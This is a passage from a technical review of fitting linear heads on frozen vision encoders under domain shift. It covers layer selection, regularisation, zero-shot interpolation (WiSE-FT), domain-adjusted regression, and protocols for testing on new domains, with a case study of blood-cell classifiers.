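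Their explanation is that late features react more to the shift. For each group, they compared the average distance between training and test images with that among the training images alone. In the last layer, test images from rare groups lay unusually far from their group's training images. This would happen if the encoder had memorised its few training examples from those groups.

In contrast, *From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo Labeling for Robust Positive Unlabeled Learning* (2026) reports that middle layers of a vision transformer detect changes in style or image quality better than late ones, because late layers mainly encode the class and may be insensitive to such changes. The two findings are compatible if late layers are insensitive to most changes in style but represent memorised images differently from new ones. In that case, the large gains on Waterbirds and CelebA depend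 partly on using an encoder that had already been trained on the source labels. A general encoder not trained on those labels would not fail at its last layer for this reason.

### One transformer on eleven benchmarks

The March 2026 study by Odonnat and colleagues used a general encoder, a vision transformer pretrained on the 14 million images of ImageNet-21k. They fitted logistic regression to the classification token at each depth. On Flowers102, a set of flower photographs, the final blocks gave the best features. On CIFAR-10 images with heavy speckle noise, accuracy peaked in the middle of the network and then fell. When they first fine-tuned the encoder on each dataset, the final layers were best on every dataset, so late layers do badly because of the mismatch with pretraining rather than their position.

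They had no direct measure of that mismatch, so they ordered the datasets by the fine-tuned model's accuracy, which was about 99% on Flowers102 and 90% on speckle noise. But noise also makes an image harder for any model to recognise, so this ordering mixes difficulty with distance from the pretraining data.

The choice of place within the block mattered too. Each entry below is the best accuracy over all depths, in percent:

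| Dataset | Act | LN2 | RC2 (block output) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers102 | 91.64 | 96.62 | 96.62 |
| CIFAR-10 | 85.30 | 92.20 | 92.07 |
| CIFAR-10, motion blur | 71.15 | 67.75 | 67.75 |
| CIFAR-10, speckle noise | 63.35 | 59.95 | 59.80 |
| DomainNet sketches | 34.90 | 33.07 | 32.99 |

Act was the best of the eight places on 7 of the 11 benchmarks, namely all five corrupted versions of CIFAR-10 and both DomainNet styles. On clean CIFAR-10 it was the worst, behind even FC2 at 89.98%. A head on Act can reproduce any head on FC2, so Act had the necessary information and its lower accuracy must have come from fitting the head, perhaps because 3,072 features are easier to overfit than 768.

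None of these numbers measures transfer between domains. For the corrupted images and the DomainNet styles, Odonnat and colleagues used 80% of each set to fit the head and 20% to test it, so the head in the sketch row was fitted on sketches. The table is evidence about the shift from pretraining data to task data, and a head fitted on photographs might do best at a different point in the encoder.

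### What the November 2026 study adds

Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, extended the comparison to 15 vision encoders and 18 datasets, averaging the patch tokens instead of using the classification token. Act was again most often the best place to read, in 65% of the 270 combinations of encoder and dataset. Because the best depth varied, they also tried always reading Act in the final block, which beat the usual block output in 64% of combinations. For encoders with 307 million parameters, the average gain ranged from 0.4 points for DINOv3 to 2.3 for a vision transformer trained on ImageNet-21k labels.

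For the 86-million-parameter transformer, however, the same rule lowered average accuracy from 61.8% to 55.2%. Reading from the best place for each dataset would have raised it to 65.2%. That choice relies on test accuracy, so 65.2% is an upper limit that a practical rule might not reach.

The possible gain was larger on harder datasets, with a rank correlation of 0.87. Part of this correlation is unavoidable, because the study defines difficulty as the error rate at the usual place, and a dataset with 99% accuracy leaves almost nothing to gain. To test whether Act does better merely because it has more features, the study compares it with FC1, which has the same number, and finds that FC1 does worse than the block output. But FC1 is a linear function of LN2 and gives a linear head no new information, so this comparison cannot show whether the number of features explains Act's advantage.

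The most relevant addition by Odonnat and colleagues is a source-to-target test, in which they fitted heads on clean CIFAR-10 and tested them on five kinds of corruption at three levels of severity. As severity rose, the best place to read moved to earlier layers, and the possible gain over the usual place grew. This supports the idea that intermediate layers help under source-to-target shift even with a general encoder. The evidence covers only corruptions of one dataset, and the researchers again picked the best places by target accuracy.

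*Rethinking the Use of Vision Transformers for AI-Generated Image Detection* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result for a different shift. Classifiers were fitted at every third layer of a frozen 24-layer CLIP encoder to separate real images from the output of one generator, ADM, then tested on several generators. Middle layers generally beat the last. Layer 12 was best on new ADM images and layer 18 on images from BigGAN. Choosing by source accuracy would therefore have favoured a middle layer, though not the best one for BigGAN. The task probably explains the difference from Uselis and Oh's results, since CLIP's training on captions does little to preserve the fine traces that generators leave in its last layers.

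### Choosing a layer in practice

With labelled target examples, one can fit heads on source data at a few places in the encoder and compare their accuracy on the target sample. Reasonable candidates are LN2, Act and the block output at about half, three quarters and full depth. Each place, like each encoder, needs its own regularisation strength. The target sample should be large enough to detect the differences in accuracy between places. With 100 examples and an accuracy near 80%, the standard error of each score is 4 points, so a lead of one or two points is a poor reason to choose another layer over the last one. The final accuracy should be estimated on other target examples, since the winning layer's score on the selection sample will tend to be too high.

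Without target labels, one can choose a layer using labeled data from several source domains. *Adaptive Transfer of Representational Signatures for LLM Reliability Detection* (2026) does this for a language model. For each layer, it fits a simple classifier on 70% of each source domain's data and scores it on the other 30%, then selects the layer with the highest average score. Because it fits and scores within the same domain, this method favors layers that separate the classes well there. Fitting on some source domains and scoring on a held-out one is closer to the real problem of classifying data from a new domain.

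Unlabelled target data are a less reliable guide. *Can You Trust Frozen Hematology Foundation Models under Acquisition Shift?* found that choosing an encoder without labels, by the spread of its predictions over classes or by agreement between models, failed on skewed data. The same scores would have the same weakness for choosing a layer.

If there is only one source domain and no target data, the last block is the natural default. LN2 is a low-risk alternative to the block output. On every benchmark in the March study, its best accuracy was between 0.4 points lower and 1.1 points higher than the block output's. Act in the final block is a riskier choice.

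Source validation can reveal a layer that is too early or an unsuitable place within the block, because both give low accuracy in every domain. For example, reading Act in the final block of the 86-million-parameter transformer cut accuracy on a dataset of textures from 69.4% to 57.1%. A layer that is too late is harder to detect because it can be highly accurate on source data and fail only in the new domain, as with CelebA.

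If accuracy is poor at every depth, changing the layer will not help much. In *Multi-Granularity 3D Kidney Lesion Characterization from CT Volumes* (2026), linear heads for detecting kidney abnormalities did best at the second-deepest of five stages, but reached an AUC of only 0.605 there, where 0.5 is chance. Fine-tuning the whole encoder gave an AUC of 0.840.

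## Fitting the head on source data

After the encoder and layer are chosen, only the head is left to train. Many heads are about equally accurate on the source data but differ on the target data, and the details of the fitting procedure determine which head results.

### The basic procedure

Because the encoder is frozen, each image has to pass through it only once. One stores the features and reuses them for every head, so trying many settings is cheap. The usual way to fit the head is logistic regression with an L2 penalty, which minimises

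(1/n) Σ_i −log p(y_i | z_i) + (λ/2) Σ_k ‖w_k‖²

over the n source examples. The first term is the average loss. The second grows with the squared length of the weight vectors, and λ sets its strength. The biases usually have no penalty.

Some penalty is necessary if a linear head can separate the source classes perfectly, which is common when there are more features than examples. Doubling all the weights and biases of such a head makes it more confident and lowers the loss, so the loss alone has no minimum.

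### Directions that the source data barely constrain

At the minimum the gradient is zero, which gives

λw_k = (1/n) Σ_i (1[y_i = k] − p(k | z_i)) z_i,

where 1[y_i = k] is 1 if example i belongs to class k and 0 otherwise. Each weight vector is therefore a weighted sum of source features. If all the source features are zero along some direction, the head's weight along it is zero too.

Directions in which the source features vary slightly are more troublesome. For a two-class head with a single weight vector, the curvature of the loss in a direction where the source features have standard deviation σ is about h = σ²/4 while the predicted probabilities are near 50%. The penalty shrinks the weight in that direction to roughly h/(h + λ) times the value that the data alone would give. The table applies this to two directions unrelated to the label, with 1,000 examples and λ = 0.01. The chance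 weight is the typical size of the weight that each direction gets from random variation in the sample.

| | Strong direction | Weak direction |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation σ in the source | 1 | 0.1 |
| Curvature h | 0.25 | 0.0025 |
| Factor h/(h + λ) | 0.96 | 0.20 |
| Chance weight without a penalty | 0.06 | 0.63 |
| Chance weight with the penalty | 0.06 | 0.13 |

Without a penalty, the weak direction typically changes a source example's score by only 0.63 × 0.1 ≈ 0.06, so validation on source data would not reveal a problem. But if a new scanner makes the features vary ten times as much in that direction, the change grows to 0.63, compared with 0.13 with the penalty.

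The penalty shrinks the head's weights on weak directions equally, whether or not those directions are useful. In the earlier dog-and-cat example, the head failed because it gave the second feature zero weight, while the target domain required a positive weight. Using a strong penalty therefore assumes that directions with little variation in the source are unimportant in the target.

### Standardising the features

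Standardising means subtracting each feature's mean and dividing by its standard deviation σ_j. One computes both from the source training data and applies the same numbers to target examples. (Using the target's own means instead is a form of domain adaptation.)

Standardising the features changes the best head's predictions if the weights are penalised, but not otherwise, because unpenalised weights can compensate for the new scale. In terms of the weights on the original features, the penalty changes from Σ w_j² to Σ σ_j²w_j², so large weights on weak features add little to it. If the weak direction in the table is a single feature, standardising raises its factor from 0.20 to 0.96 and its chance weight to about 0.6, which removes nearly all the penalty's protection.

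Standardising makes sense if the features' scales are arbitrary, or if a few very large features would otherwise dominate. If the scales carry information, dividing all features by one common number is safer, because it keeps their relative spread and still makes λ comparable between encoders. The most accurate head that HaoChen and colleagues tested went beyond keeping the spread, since multiplying by Σ favours the directions with the most variance.

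### Choosing the penalty

In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, CLIP's developers chose the regularisation strength λ by searching between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁶ on validation data. They started with seven widely spaced values and repeatedly halved the interval around the best one, then refitted the head on the training and validation data together. Their features came from the layer before CLIP's final linear projection, and the recipe has no standardisation step.

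With several source domains, one can choose λ by accuracy on domains left out of the fitting. With a single domain, validation often can't distinguish between a wide range of penalties. For example, with 2,000 validation images and 90% accuracy, the standard error is 0.7 percentage points. If one suspects that weak directions reflect the hospital or camera, a reasonable choice is the largest penalty whose accuracy is within one standard error of the best.

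### Unequal classes

A head fitted on unbalanced data learns the source's class proportions. If 10% of the slides show cancer, this contributes about ln(0.1/0.9) = −2.2 to the head's log-odds. The common remedy is to weight each example of class k by n/(K n_k), where n is the total number of examples, K is the number of classes and n_k is the number of examples in class k, so that all classes have equal total weight. If the logistic model is correct and the penalty is weak, the weighting mainly changes the biases. If the unweighted head gives a slide a 30% probability of cancer, the weighted head would give it 79%.

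Whether to balance the class weights depends on the target. Balanced weights suit a target with equal classes, or a measure that counts all classes equally, but they make the predicted probabilities wrong when the target classes are unequal, for example if 10% of target slides show cancer. If one knows the target proportions π′_k, one can fit the head without class weights and add ln(π′_k/π_k) to each class's bias, where π_k are the source proportions. This correction is valid if each class has the same distribution of features in both domains.

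Class weights can also change the direction of the weight vectors. A rare class contributes little to the average loss, so the penalty shrinks its weights more, and class weights counteract this. But if the classes are separable and the penalty is close to zero, class weights make little difference because the head approaches the max-margin solution with or without them. Class weights also don't correct for a spurious feature within a class, such as the background in Waterbirds. A later section covers balancing the groups defined by such features.

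### Class means and nearest neighbours

The penalty also connects logistic regression to the class-mean head. When λ is very large, the weights are small and every class gets a probability near 1/K. With equal classes, the condition for the minimum then becomes

w_k ≈ (μ_k − μ) / (Kλ),

where μ_k is the mean of class k and μ is the overall mean. Up to a common scale, these are class-mean weights. Changing λ therefore moves the head between the max-margin solution and something close to a class-mean head.

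This helps explain why class means were so much more accurate on the target than unpenalised logistic regression in the experiment by HaoChen and colleagues. A strong penalty might have closed much of that gap, but they did not test one. Class means are also hard to overfit with few labels, but they ignore differences in variance, so they are usually somewhat less accurate on the source.

A nearest-neighbour classifier stores the source features and assigns each new example the most common label among its closest neighbours. It can represent curved boundaries but depends on individual source examples. If the target features form a separate cluster, all the source examples are far away, and small differences between large distances determine the label. Comparing new examples with class means instead averages out some of the noise from individual source examples.

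### Fitting the head can reduce robustness

CLIP's zero-shot head uses no source labels, so comparing it with a head fitted on source data directly tests the effect of those labels. When CLIP's developers fitted a logistic regression head on ImageNet's training set, accuracy on ImageNet rose by 9.2 points to 85.4%, but average accuracy over seven shifted test sets fell slightly. Accuracy rose on ImageNet-V2, the set most like ImageNet, but fell by 1.9 points on ImageNet-A, 2.8 on ImageNet Sketch, 3.8 on ObjectNet and 4.7 on ImageNet-R. The changes on the other two sets, both made of video frames, were insignificant.

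Fitting the head did not change the encoder, so feature distortion cannot explain these losses. However, a head fitted on photographs can still rely on properties that predict the label only in those photographs. The CLIP paper, *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, suggests such spurious correlations as a possible cause but gives no confident answer. The text embeddings in the zero-shot head also reflect pretraining on a much wider range of images, including sketches and paintings.

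They also fitted heads between these two extremes, on 1, 2, 4 and up to 128 images per class. The head needed 16 images per class to match the zero-shot head's accuracy on ImageNet, and at that point the zero-shot head was clearly more accurate under shift. Heads fitted on few images still had more effective robustness than ordinary ImageNet models, but this advantage shrank as the number of images grew and had almost disappeared with the full training set.

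Accuracy drops at first because logistic regression starts without the information in the class names. It needed a median of 5.4 labelled images per class to match the zero-shot head across the datasets tested, and 184 on one of them. An ordinary L2 penalty does not use the class names either, since it shrinks the weights towards zero rather than towards the zero-shot weights.

### Interpolating with the zero-shot head

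Wortsman and colleagues combine the two heads by averaging their weights, a method they call WiSE-FT. It also works when the encoder has been fine-tuned, but the version for linear heads is simpler. Let W₀ and b₀ be the weights and biases of the zero-shot head, and W₁ and b₁ those of the fitted head. For a mixing coefficient α between 0 and 1, the logits of the combined head are

[(1 − α)W₀ + αW₁]z + (1 − α)b₀ + αb₁
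= (1 − α)(W₀z + b₀) + α(W₁z + b₁).

For two linear heads on the same features, averaging the weights gives the same result as averaging the logits, and the combined head takes no more compute to run than either original. Cross-entropy is convex in the logits, so the combined head's loss on any dataset, including the target, is at most the weighted average of the two original losses. Its accuracy, however, may be lower than the weighted average of the two original accuracies.

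Wortsman and colleagues tested this on CLIP's largest vision transformer with their own fitted head. The accuracies are in percent:

| Test set | Zero-shot (α = 0) | α = 0.5 | α = 0.8 | Fitted (α = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.6 | 83.7 | 85.3 | 85.2 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 70.5 | 76.3 | 76.9 | 75.8 |
| ImageNet-R | 89.0 | 89.6 | 87.9 | 85.3 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 60.9 | 63.0 | 61.4 | 58.7 |
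| ObjectNet | 69.1 | 70.7 | 69.3 | 67.2 |
| ImageNet-A | 77.7 | 79.7 | 78.5 | 76.1 |
| Average of the five shifted sets | 73.4 | 75.9 | 74.8 | 72.6 |

With α = 0.5, the combined head beat both originals on all five shifted sets but lost 1.5 points on ImageNet. With α = 0.8, it lost nothing on ImageNet and still beat the fitted head by 2.2 points under shift. Choosing α by ImageNet accuracy would give 0.8 or more, so source data can't be used to find the best value under shift. Wortsman and colleagues recommend 0.5 if nothing is known about the target. For the two CLIP encoders they examined in detail, 0.5 was within 0.1 points of the best average under shift.

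The combined head can be more accurate than either head alone because the two make different mistakes and differ in confidence. Suppose that, on a sketch of a dog, the zero-shot head's logit for "dog" is 3 higher than its logit for "wolf", while the fitted head's logit for "wolf" is 1 higher than its logit for "dog". After averaging, "dog" is ahead by 1. Wortsman and colleagues found that the gap between the largest and second-largest logits was wider for the zero-shot head under shift and for the fitted head on ImageNet. When the two heads predicted different classes on shifted images, the combined head usually made the same prediction as the zero-shot head, except on ImageNet-V2.

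The scale of the logits matters when averaging the fitted head with the zero-shot head. Doubling W₁ and b₁ does not change the classes the fitted head predicts, but it doubles that head's influence on the average. When Wortsman and colleagues applied the method to ALIGN, a model similar to CLIP, they first rescaled the zero-shot weights to make the probabilities better calibrated. Averaging the weights also requires both heads to use the same features. If one head uses features from before CLIP's final projection and the other uses features from after it, their logits can be averaged but not their weights.

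The next table gives ImageNet accuracy followed by average accuracy on the five shifted sets:

| Encoder | Zero-shot | α = 0.5 | Fitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 68.4 / 58.4 | 78.2 / 61.0 | 79.9 / 57.2 |
| ALIGN | 76.4 / 74.6 | 83.7 / 76.3 | 85.1 / 73.1 |
| ViT-H/14 pretrained on JFT-300M | 72.9 / 65.3 | 81.5 / 69.8 | 84.0 / 67.5 |

The last encoder was trained on images labelled with about 18,000 classes, without captions. Its "zero-shot" head reuses the existing weights for classes that match ImageNet's. The fitted head was more accurate than the zero-shot head under shift as well. Fitting therefore does not always reduce accuracy on new domains, although interpolation still helped.

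The zero-shot head sometimes did best. On YTBB-Robust, a set of video frames, it scored 95.8%, compared with 89.7% for the halfway mixture and 66.5% for the fitted head. The CLIP paper had reported no significant change on frames from the same source, so the size of the fitted head's loss probably depends on details of the set-up.

Wortsman and colleagues also compared interpolation with other ways of fitting a head, including weight decay, an L1 penalty and label smoothing. One method replaces the usual penalty with λ‖W − W₀‖², which keeps the weights close to those of the zero-shot head, W₀. Distillation trains the head to match the zero-shot head's outputs as well as the labels. Interpolation either performed at least as well as these methods or needed less computation, since testing a new α requires no retraining.

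On average across seven datasets, a small α was best with one labeled example per class, and larger values were better with more data. With 16 ImageNet images per class, a halfway mixture on CLIP ViT-B/16 scored 73.0% on ImageNet and 77.6% on ImageNet-R. CoOp, which replaces the wording of CLIP's prompts with learned vectors, scored 71.7% and 75.3%.

Later work shows that interpolation is less predictable once the encoder has changed. *Masked Images Are Counterfactual Samples for Robust Fine-tuning* (2023) reports that an intermediate α was not close to optimal for its fine-tuned CLIP models, perhaps because their weights had moved too far from the pretrained ones. Linear heads on the same frozen encoder don't have this problem, because averaging their weights averages their logits exactly. *Benchmarking Low-Shot Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (2023) adapts the method to encoders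 without a zero-shot head by averaging a linear-probed model with one fine-tuned from it, which requires unfreezing the encoder.

### Domain-adjusted regression for several source domains

If the source data come from several labelled domains, the differences between them offer another way to fit a more robust head, and no text encoder is needed. In *Domain-Adjusted Regression*, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2022) propose DARE, which adjusts each domain's features before fitting a shared head. An experiment with oracle heads, covered in the next section, motivated the method.

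Let μ_e and Σ_e be the mean and covariance matrix of the features in source domain e. Multiplying the features by Σ_e^(−1/2) whitens them, so that they have variance one in every direction and no correlations. DARE then finds the weight matrix W that minimises

Σ_e E_e[ℓ(WΣ_e^(−1/2)z, y)]

subject to

softmax(WΣ_e^(−1/2)μ_e) = (1/K, …, 1/K) for every source domain e.

Here E_e is the average over domain e and ℓ is the logistic loss. The constraint requires the head to give all classes the same probability at each domain's mean. The mean then adds the same amount to every logit, which cancels in the softmax, so subtracting the mean is unnecessary. This matters in a new domain, where the mean is unknown.

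The target's covariance is unknown too. Rosenfeld and colleagues therefore average the whitening matrices of the source domains and predict with

softmax(WMz), where M is the average of Σ_e^(−1/2) over the source domains.

In practice, they replace the strict constraint with a penalty on non-uniform predictions at the domain means. Like standardising, whitening amplifies low-variance directions, so they mix each covariance matrix with a small multiple of the identity matrix. With their usual setting of 10%, whitening multiplies a direction with variance 0.001 by about 3 instead of 32.

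DARE's guarantee assumes that each domain's features are a linear transformation of shared hidden variables, and that the same rule links these variables to the label in every domain. Under these assumptions, DARE has the lowest possible worst-case error over a set of target domains. In this set, the features may change freely in directions along which the source means already differ, but only to a limited extent in other directions, and the overall size of the mean is also limited. DARE achieves this error by ignoring the directions in which the source means differ, even if they contain useful information.

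Rosenfeld and colleagues tested it on four DomainBed datasets, holding out one domain at a time. All the heads used the same frozen ResNet-50 features. Averaging their results over the held-out domains gives the following accuracies, in percent:

| Dataset | Logistic regression | Logistic regression, domains reweighted | DARE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office-Home | 66.0 | 67.0 | 69.2 |
| PACS | 83.9 | 84.0 | 84.9 |
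| VLCS | 77.9 | 78.1 | 77.7 |
| DomainNet | 40.1 | 41.9 | 42.4 |

The middle column uses ordinary logistic regression but gives less weight to larger domains. On DomainNet, this change accounts for most of DARE's gain. The improvement was clearest on Office-Home, at about 3 points on every held-out domain. On VLCS, the average did not improve, and accuracy on one domain fell from 66.1% to 62.5%.

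Removing either the whitening or the constraint usually lowered accuracy. Rosenfeld and colleagues attribute the benefit to better alignment, meaning that the best heads for different domains become more similar after whitening. But alignment improved most on VLCS, where accuracy did not, so alignment can't be the whole explanation.

The encoder was also fine-tuned on the source domains before it was frozen, so gains on a general encoder could differ. With only three source domains, as in PACS, the constraint covers at most three directions out of 2,048. The constraint is also poorly suited to very unequal classes, because the domain mean then lies close to the most common class, but the head still has to treat all classes as equally likely there.

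With unlabelled target examples, one can drop the constraint and whiten with the target's own covariance, without refitting the head. The theory for this version requires examples in proportion to the square of the number of features, or about 4 million for ResNet-50 before constant factors. In experiments, it did no better than methods designed for domain adaptation, and Rosenfeld and colleagues suggest this was because they had too few examples.

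## Testing on new domains and finding the cause of errors

Several of the experiments on layers and heads used settings chosen by target accuracy, so someone without target labels should expect lower scores. A fair test does not use target labels to choose any setting. If accuracy is then poor, the same labels can help find the cause.

### A test protocol

A test domain should be whatever will be new when the classifier is in use, such as a hospital, a camera or an image generator, and none of its data should be used for fitting. Images of the same person should also not be split between fitting and testing. Otherwise, a head can score well on a patient's second image merely because it resembles the first.

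The experimenter uses the source data to fit the head and to choose the encoder, layer and regularisation strength. The experimenter uses target labels only for final scoring, unless part of the target data is set aside for making those choices.

The results should include accuracy on new source examples and on each target domain separately, along with each class's recall (the share of its examples that the head labels correctly). The number of test domains matters more than the number of images. Ten thousand images from two hospitals give a precise estimate of accuracy at those two but little information about a third, so repeating the test with different domains held out is worthwhile.

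A copy of the encoder with random weights is a useful control, since a linear head can get some accuracy from features without pretraining. *Promises & Perils of EEG Foundation Models* (Maye-Lasserre, Nguyen and Simidjievski, 2026) reports this control for 23 frozen encoder configurations on 34 datasets of EEG, which are recordings of the brain's electrical activity. The heads were always tested on new people, and the search over head settings was the same for the pretrained and random copies. The heads also included a small trained step that pooled the tokens. Scores were in Cohen's kappa, which is 0 at chance and 1 for perfect prediction.

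Pretraining added 0.162 for sleep staging and 0.105 for clinical classification, but only 0.029 for recognising imagined movements. On one imagined-movement dataset, the encoder REVE scored 0.18 higher than EEG-DINO, but pretraining had added only about 0.05 to each. Most of the difference was present with random weights, so it was poor evidence about which pretraining was better. Hand-computed features are a second useful baseline. When the heads on both the pretrained and random-weight copies also received frequency and covariance statistics of the signal, the average gain from pretraining fell from 0.070 to 0.002.

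### Measuring calibration

A head is calibrated if its stated confidence matches its accuracy, so that it is right on 80% of the examples to which it gives a probability of 80%. The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). One sorts the predictions into bins by the probability of the predicted class and computes

ECE = Σ_b (n_b/n) × |accuracy in bin b − average confidence in bin b|,

where n_b of the n predictions fall in bin b. Suppose a head makes 800 predictions with an average confidence of 95%, of which 60% are right, and 200 with an average confidence of 55%, of which 50% are right. The ECE is then 0.8 × 0.35 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.29.

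A head can be well calibrated without being accurate. In a two-class task with equally common classes, a head that gives every example a probability of about 50% is well calibrated but useless. A head can also rank examples well and still be badly overconfident, which matters if a doctor reviews only the cases where the head is uncertain.

### Effective robustness depends on the ID test set

Effective robustness is a model's OOD accuracy minus the OOD accuracy predicted from its ID accuracy, so computing it requires choosing a test set to count as in-distribution. When models were trained on different data, this choice can change which one looks more robust. Suppose two models both score 40% on ImageNet-V2. Model A was trained on ImageNet, and scores 52% on ImageNet and 30% on a test set of captioned Flickr photographs. Model B was trained on captioned Flickr photographs, and scores 46% and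 42%. Relative to their ImageNet accuracy, A loses 12 points on ImageNet-V2 and B loses 6, so B looks more robust. Relative to their Flickr accuracy, A gains 10 points and B loses 2, so A looks more robust.

Shi and colleagues found this reversal in real models. They compared 36 models trained on ImageNet with 13 CLIP models trained on YFCC-15M, and built a YFCC test set by matching captions with class names. The CLIP models were generally above the ImageNet models' line when ID accuracy was measured on ImageNet, and mostly below it when ID accuracy was measured on YFCC. A model tends to score lower on an ID test set that differs from its training data, which lowers its predicted OOD accuracy and so raises its apparent robustness.

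Their remedy predicts OOD accuracy from two ID accuracies, x and y, one for each training dataset:

β(x, y) = expit(w_x logit(x) + w_y logit(y) + b)

The table gives the average effective robustness of zero-shot CLIP models on four shifted versions of ImageNet, in points:

| CLIP models | ImageNet as the only ID set | Two ID sets |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on YFCC-15M | 2.59 | 0.77 |
| Trained on 15 million LAION images | 5.96 | 0.00 |
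| Public OpenCLIP models trained on LAION | 22.59 | 1.30 |

The two-set baseline also fits much better. For ImageNet and LAION models, it explains 98% of the variation in accuracy on ImageNet-R, while a baseline using ImageNet alone explains 22%. Shi and colleagues conclude that zero-shot CLIP models have no real advantage in effective robustness. There are some exceptions to the averages, such as the OpenCLIP models, which still have 7.5 points of effective robustness on ImageNet-R.

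Despite this conclusion, CLIP is just as accurate on sketches, so someone choosing an encoder still benefits from that accuracy, whatever its source. A LAION test set measures accuracy on varied web images, so including it in the baseline removes much of the benefit of having learned from such images. This is compatible with Fang and colleagues' finding that CLIP's robustness comes from its data.

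The method requires knowing each model's training data, which OpenAI has not published for the original CLIP. It also assumes that the ID test sets are closer to each other than to the shifted ones. Frozen encoders make "in-distribution" ambiguous, because the source domain is in-distribution for the fitted head but not necessarily for the encoder. Effective robustness should therefore always be reported with OOD accuracy, and it adds no further information when the encoders have almost the same source accuracy.

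### The oracle-head test

Poor target accuracy can come from the features or from the head. To find out which, one divides the labelled target examples into a fitting part and a test part, fits a new linear head on the fitting part with the encoder unchanged, and compares it with the source head on the test part. This oracle head can use only target labels, or source and target labels together. The joint version tests whether a single head can serve both domains. If the source head does badly on the target, the results suggest these causes:

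| Oracle fitted on target labels | Oracle fitted on both | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | Accurate in both domains | The source data did not lead to the right head |
| Accurate | Inaccurate in one domain | The domains need different linear heads |
| Inaccurate | Inaccurate on the target | The features do not separate the target classes linearly |

The middle row corresponds to the dog-and-cat example with the target animals' positions swapped.

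The oracle's accuracy on the target domain should be compared with that of an encoder trained on all the domains together, because the target images may be harder or their labels less reliable. The oracle's score can also be low because there were too few target labels to fit its linear head well. To check this, it helps to fit the head on half of the labels, then on all of them, and compare the accuracies. If accuracy is still rising, the features may be better than the low score would indicate.

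Rosenfeld and colleagues used the joint version on DomainBed datasets. They fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on the source domains, froze it, fitted a head on 80% of the examples from every domain, including the target, and tested it on the remaining target examples. The head was roughly 10 to 15 points more accurate than the best domain generalization methods of the time. Its accuracy was usually close to that of a whole network trained on all the domains, though on a few domains it was about 5 points lower. This result motivated DARE because it showed that the fine-tuned features contained most of the information needed for a good classifier, but the heads fitted on source labels did not use it.

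Oracle heads fitted on the original pretrained features, before any fine-tuning, did not do as well as those fitted on the fine-tuned features. This control was meant to rule out the trivial explanation that 2,048 features are enough for a linear head to fit almost anything. It also shows that fine-tuning on the source domains supplied part of the useful structure, so replacing the head on a ResNet-50 kept frozen after pretraining would not give the same gains.

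This does not necessarily contradict the theory of Kumar and colleagues that fine-tuning damages features, because the two studies measured different things. Kumar and colleagues tested heads fitted on source labels, while the oracle of Rosenfeld and colleagues used a head fitted on target labels. Fine-tuning can move source features away from target features, so that the first kind of head fails, and still leave the target classes separable for the second kind. Rosenfeld and colleagues also fine-tuned on several domains at once, and their encoder may have been weak enough for fine-tuning to help. Their experiment does not test their inference that a small amount of target data would be enough to refit the head, because their oracle used 80% of the target domain.

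More recent evidence is more favourable to frozen features. In *Feature-Space Planes Searcher*, Cheng, Jiang and colleagues (2025) fitted joint oracle heads on a frozen ResNet and a frozen vision transformer, ViT-B/16, using three standard domain adaptation benchmarks. On most pairs of domains, these heads were more accurate than current methods that adapt to unlabelled target data. On VisDA-2017, one of the benchmarks, images of the same class were also closer together in feature space than images of different classes, even across domains. Cheng and colleagues point out that such heads can't be used in normal domain adaptation because they need target labels. For the same reason, the heads' lead over the other methods shows that the classes are separable but not how much accuracy a better encoder could add. How well frozen features work under domain shift evidently varies with the encoder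 and the task.

### Fifteen encoders on blood cells

The August 2026 study *Can You Trust Frozen Hematology Foundation Models under Acquisition Shift?* applies most of this protocol to one medical task. The researchers fitted logistic regression on features from 15 frozen encoders to sort white blood cells into five types. The source was Acevedo, a set of 10,298 images from one type of scanner. The targets came from three other datasets: Matek, MLL23 and Raabin, whose images come from a smartphone and a microscope. The table gives macro F1 for 7 of the 15 encoders and for a small network trained from scratch:

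| Encoder | Main pretraining data | Acevedo (source) | Matek | MLL23 | Raabin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DinoBloom-L | Blood cells | 0.997 | 0.648 | 0.552 | 0.385 |
| DinoBloom-S | Blood cells | 0.995 | 0.613 | 0.671 | 0.341 |
| RedDino | Red blood cells | 0.994 | 0.544 | 0.704 | 0.450 |
| DINOv2-B | General images | 0.991 | 0.595 | 0.650 | 0.444 |
| Lunit-DINO | Tissue slides | 0.995 | 0.409 | 0.609 | 0.288 |
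| Phikon | Tissue slides | 0.995 | 0.448 | 0.410 | 0.265 |
| CLIP-B/16 | Captioned images | 0.981 | 0.387 | 0.386 | 0.337 |
| ResNet-18 | None | 0.908 | 0.584 | 0.255 | 0.096 |

All 15 encoders scored between 0.98 and 0.997 on the source dataset. The paper reports a drop of 34 to 72% on other datasets, although the drops calculated from its individual scores range from 29% for RedDino on MLL23 to 75% for a small DINOv2 on Raabin. The source scores may be somewhat optimistic, because many images lacked patient identifiers and the researchers had to split the data by image rather than by patient.

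The ranking of the encoders also changed. DinoBloom-L was the best encoder on the source and on Matek, but fifth on Raabin and tenth on MLL23, where its macro F1 was 0.15 lower than RedDino's. The researchers then used each dataset in turn as the source. Over the 12 pairs of source and target, the median rank correlation between source and target scores was 0.45, and in 8 pairs the best encoder on the source was not the best on the target. With a nearest-neighbour classifier the median correlation was 0.65, which is still too low to choose an encoder safely from its source score.

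Image size accounts for part of DinoBloom-L's low rank. All the encoders received images of 224 by 224 pixels, but DinoBloom's default is 518. On a smaller sample at 518 pixels, DinoBloom-L's score rose from 0.559 to 0.628, still below RedDino (0.646) and DinoBloom-S (0.698).

Recall by class shows an error that is hard to see in the overall scores. On MLL23, the head on DinoBloom-B scored 0.553 overall and the head on DINOv2-B scored 0.650, but their recall on lymphocytes, one of the most common cell types, was 16% and 82%. The DinoBloom-B head labelled 57% of lymphocytes as neutrophils.

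### Features or head?

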